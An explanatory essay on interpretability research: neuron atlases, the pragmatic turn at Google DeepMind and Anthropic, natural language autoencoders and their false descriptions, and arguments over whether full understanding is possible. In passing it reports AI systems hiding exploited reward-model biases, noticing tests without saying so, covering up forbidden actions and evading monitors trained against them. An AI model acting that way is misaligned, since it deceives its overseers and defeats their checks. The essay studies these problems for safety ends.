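Two such figures can be far apart even when both are correct. Suppose a laboratory understood what 90 percent of the Llama model's 458,752 neurons do individually, and had also worked out how 10 million pairs of neurons affect each other. The model has about 105 billion possible pairs, so the laboratory would have explained 90 percent of the neurons but less than 0.01 percent of the pairs.

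The number of neuron pairs is an invented denominator, and probably an unfair one, because most pairs hardly affect each other. Turner and colleagues could remove 70 percent of the virtual weights in their small model with almost no loss. But nobody knows how many of a large model's interactions matter, so the right denominator is unknown. Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement that the share is tiny than as a measurement.

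Hilton may also require more before he counts something as understood. Judged by its own matching sampling principle, his centre has fully explained only networks with a few dozen weights. In a model with a trillion weights, 0.01 percent is 100 million weights, so by that standard "less than 0.01 percent" would, if anything, overstate how much is understood.

Cammarata's denominator has the advantage that anyone can count it. Hilton's is closer to what researchers in ambitious interpretability set out to explain, and by that standard a model with nine tenths of its neurons labelled is still mostly unexplained.

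### Inside and outside the atlas

Unlike a feature list, a full neuron atlas would still have a length known from the start, so a laboratory could track its progress. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. At a hypothetical 10 cents per description, labelling them all would cost about $270,000. If 3 percent could not be explained, about 80,000 poles would remain, each identified by layer and number. The gaps in the 2003 genome sequence also had known positions, which let later teams work on them one at a time.

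The atlas would need an error limit as well. Transluce's labels cover every neuron in the Llama model, so by a simple count that atlas was finished in 2024. A stricter criterion could require each description to reach a set score on a simulation test, over a set collection of texts and range of activations. Goodfire's methods could supply such a test, but researchers have not agreed on the score, the texts or the range.

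Even an atlas that passed would leave out attention heads, which contain no neurons of this kind. Anthropic's attribution graphs could not explain attention heads either. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes neuron layers as fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects to need parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream.

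The atlas would also need to include the connections between neurons. A label such as "promotes the word John" leaves out which earlier neurons activated this one, and whether they were responding to a question about the Bible or about passwords. Tigges and colleagues trace such connections to work out a neuron's modes, and Arora and colleagues trace them to find circuits. A complete list of connections for a large model would be far longer than the list of neurons, and its length is unknown.

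Cammarata acknowledges that his findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Balsam's examples from vision models suggest that they may matter a good deal. A rabbit takes up several dimensions of a model's activations, with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks, its activations trace a matching movement, so the model seems to track the animal's body and its position in space together. If several neurons share that work, each could be correctly labelled "wolf" and a reader of the atlas would still not know where the wolf was.

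## Two laboratories that stopped aiming at a complete account

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for full explanations ten months before Cammarata's essay appeared, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change two months after it. Both teams had helped build the methods a complete account would need, and both chose smaller questions they could hope to answer.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

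Nanda and seven colleagues announced the DeepMind change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering. It would now work directly on problems it thinks people must solve for very capable AI to turn out well, prefer those that suit its skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test on today's models that stands in for a problem researchers expect later. For example, to prepare for future models that might keep secrets, researchers can train a current model to keep a secret and see which methods recover it. They know the secret, so they can tell whether a method worked.

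The team's own results supported this change, since its sparse autoencoders had detected harmful requests less well than a simple linear probe. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda described work that had influenced him, including Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when researchers were testing it.

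The team also changed how it chooses methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest ones, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something new only after those fail. Under this rule, the team would have tried the linear probe before it trained a sparse autoencoder. The paper still allows research driven by curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task to validate any findings.

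A project of this kind can end because its question is bounded. Someone asks why a model did something, or whether it can do something, and the researchers stop when their answer survives a check that does not depend on the method that produced it. They do not need to know how many features the model has, but they also learn little about anything they did not ask. A commenter under DeepMind's post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, especially before they had worked out the theories. The objection is a fair warning to any field that funds only projects with a proxy task. DeepMind's allowance for exploration partly answers it, and the examples leave out the many people whose curiosity led nowhere.

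### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had stated its earlier aim in stronger terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 of creating the analogue of a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. Lindsey describes the aim more technically, as decomposing a network into interpretable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. The announcement of 3 December 2026 replaces that aim with research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

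Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that turning activations into text is proving tractable. Most of the argument is about urgency. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they had been instructed not to take. Anyone investigating such an incident needs to know what drove the model's decision, and the model's own account may omit it.

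If Nanda is right about the barriers, more time may not produce a complete account. Anthropic's reason was urgency, which would justify dropping that goal even if a complete account were certain to arrive in ten years. Anthropic's decision is therefore only weak evidence about whether one is possible.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic method that best illustrates the new approach. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single layer and position in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one and tries to reproduce the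 activations from the description.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, as with a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to a small error.

This objective does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the explained variance rose. The team therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each position, and later added a penalty that helped keep the output readable. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

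One of the team's case studies addressed a bounded question, why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian example, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them does not prove that they caused the behaviour, but it is strong support from a source other than the autoencoder.

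The auditing benchmark was a harder test. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, which was that it had learned they exploited errors in reward models.

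Agents that could only talk to the model and use the autoencoder, with no access to the training data, found the root cause in some runs. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked so well that the autoencoder added nothing.

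Some of the team's choices favoured the method. An autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described particular habits but did not connect them to reward models. The team succeeded with one trained on an earlier layer, where previous work had already found a relevant feature. An auditor who did not know what was wrong would not have this hint. The team also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that read them. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

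### A good score for false text

Descriptions can be false even when their reconstruction score is high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat as the score rises. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. But the team could test only claims about the input, because those can be checked against the text. Investigators mostly want to know what the model was thinking, which can't be checked that way.

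*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers varied the summaries on which training starts. An autoencoder started on entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the normal autoencoders, although 99.3 percent of what it wrote was implausible.

This can happen because the two copies learn together. If the verbalizer consistently writes "whales" when the activations represent tax law, the reconstructor learns to turn "whales" into the activations for tax law, and the score is excellent. Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the scores hardly fell. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a consistent false meaning would survive because translation preserves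 the meaning of "whales".

Interventions are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code for something else, changing it to "mouse" should not have had this effect.

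The researchers used the same kind of reasoning to check whether the model suspects it is being tested, where nobody can observe the right answer. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted, and on 7 of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Only 2 of 50 real coding conversations counted, and both were about designing evaluations. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every one. These comparisons show that the measure moves in the right direction, but a share of 20 percent does not mean the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is being tested.

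*The pragmatic interpretability trap* uses these autoencoders to criticise the pragmatic approach as a whole. It says that they fail as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and fail as monitors, because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it reports. The first complaint is correct. The second is too strong when an investigator treats a description as a lead and checks it, as the team did with the Russian answers. It is more serious for continuous monitoring, where nobody can check every lead. Lindsey says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools but does not think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

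### The argument that there is no end point

Neither change of direction settles whether a complete account is possible. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes and a paragraph takes less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph description would have to be a billion times smaller than the weights. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Shortening a description also leaves out unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

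As evidence from the field's record, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule.

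The objection about length applies only to an account that a person must hold in mind all at once. Nobody can hold three billion letters of DNA in mind either, and geneticists look up the part they need. A complete account of a network could also be very long and still be useful if readers could find the relevant part. The loss of unusual cases is a stronger objection, but it applies to the pragmatic tools too, since a 500-token description leaves things out.

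A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, considered whether it would be enough to be able to answer any particular question about a network, given plenty of time, without knowing everything about it. The commenter argued that this would still require all the detail, because being sure of an answer means showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network would overturn it. For example, researchers might find the circuit that makes a model refuse to write malware and predict that the model will refuse. That prediction would be wrong if a component they had not studied switched the circuit off whenever a prompt contained a certain date.

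Someone could settle for a good argument without certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this approach, but pointed to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher ablates one, and to negative heads, which push against the answer other components favour. Both can make an important component look unimportant. The commenter also said that a researcher who accepts fallible answers to particular questions is hard to distinguish from a pragmatic one.

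Work on small networks partly supports this worry. Bushnaq and colleagues searched their decomposed language model for damaging deletions and found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that changed its output drastically when removed. But Gross and colleagues used compact proofs to establish a limit on the damage such surprises could do in a tiny network, without examining every detail. So the commenter's claim is too strong in principle, though it may well hold in practice for large models, because the shortest proofs gave weak guarantees even for the tiny network.

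### Gao's case for continuing

Gao accepts that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding and that full understanding may be impossible. But Gao argues that nobody has a good definition of artificial general intelligence either, and that AI has improved very quickly without one, because researchers had other measures to improve on.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two kinds of tests. For features, researchers would write explanations of when each one activates, replace the real activations with ones simulated from the explanations, and measure how much worse the model performs. For circuits, they would apply causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests. Gao takes this to mean that the field is not held back by a missing definition. Researchers can make progress on weaker tests, move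 to stricter ones, and replace any that turn out to be flawed.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 circuit for choosing the right name to end a sentence with OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. The 2022 circuit included over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the neurons unexplained. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable, and that neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao also argues that few people want to write up a result that passes a stricter test, because it may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test, so the field should value rigour more.

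The comparison with AI benchmarks is weaker than Gao suggests. A model that solves more programming problems is useful whatever its developers mean by general intelligence, whereas a circuit that passes a stricter test may not be useful for anything yet. A test on which every method scores zero also can't show which method is closest to passing. The Human Genome Project partly supports Gao, since the consortium seems to have set its 95 percent threshold after work began. But the consortium could count finished letters the same way every year, while Gao expects the field to keep changing its measures.

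Another commenter suggested fully understanding one-layer models before moving to two layers, then four. This would give the field a series of end points, but each would need the definition that Gao wants to postpone. The Alignment Research Center's difficulties with a 432-weight network suggest that even the first stage could take a long time under a strict definition.

Gao's main reason for persisting is that understanding should last longer than the alternatives. Print statements give a programmer a few clues at a time about a faulty program, while a debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, knowing why a safety method works should help predict when it will stop working, especially on future models that may be very different.

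A commenter who agreed with Gao argued that ambitious interpretability might have a higher ceiling than pragmatic methods, many of which find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. Training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms may only teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Using the signal to choose between training methods is safer, but still creates some pressure to evade the monitor. Ambitious interpretability might do better because it would let developers find and correct the cause of the behaviour, and because its signals might be harder to evade. The commenter thinks a research programme should count as promising if it could produce results in ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

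This is a good argument for continuing some ambitious work, which the critic who raised the issue of hidden structure also supports. But it does not show that Anthropic chose wrongly. Greater long-term potential is little help to someone investigating an incident this year, and nobody has shown that a detailed account of a large model would be harder to evade than a monitor.

### Explanatory optimism

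Gao's programme depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise to cases outside their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. Hendrycks and Hiscott call a very similar idea a mere assumption, so the two sides largely agree about what is in doubt.

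Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a target for the field. They hold that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of rival explanations for tiny networks, which casts doubt on whether there is only one ideal explanation, although requiring a match at every layer would rule out many of them.

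The conjecture covers only what a network has generalised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Memorisation weakens the argument from file size, since much of a terabyte could be memorised facts that need listing more than explaining. But in unusual cases a model may be following one of the faulty rules, which the conjecture does not cover.

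The evidence so far is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm for modular addition that anyone who knows trigonometry can follow. Cammarata's audits suggest that most neurons in large models have a describable function, but they don't show whether people can understand what thousands of neurons do together.

Pragmatic interpretability depends on a weaker form of the same optimism. A natural language autoencoder can help an investigator only if words can express whatever in the activations drove the model's behaviour. The verbalizer would still write an explanation even if English had no good description of the model's reason for acting.
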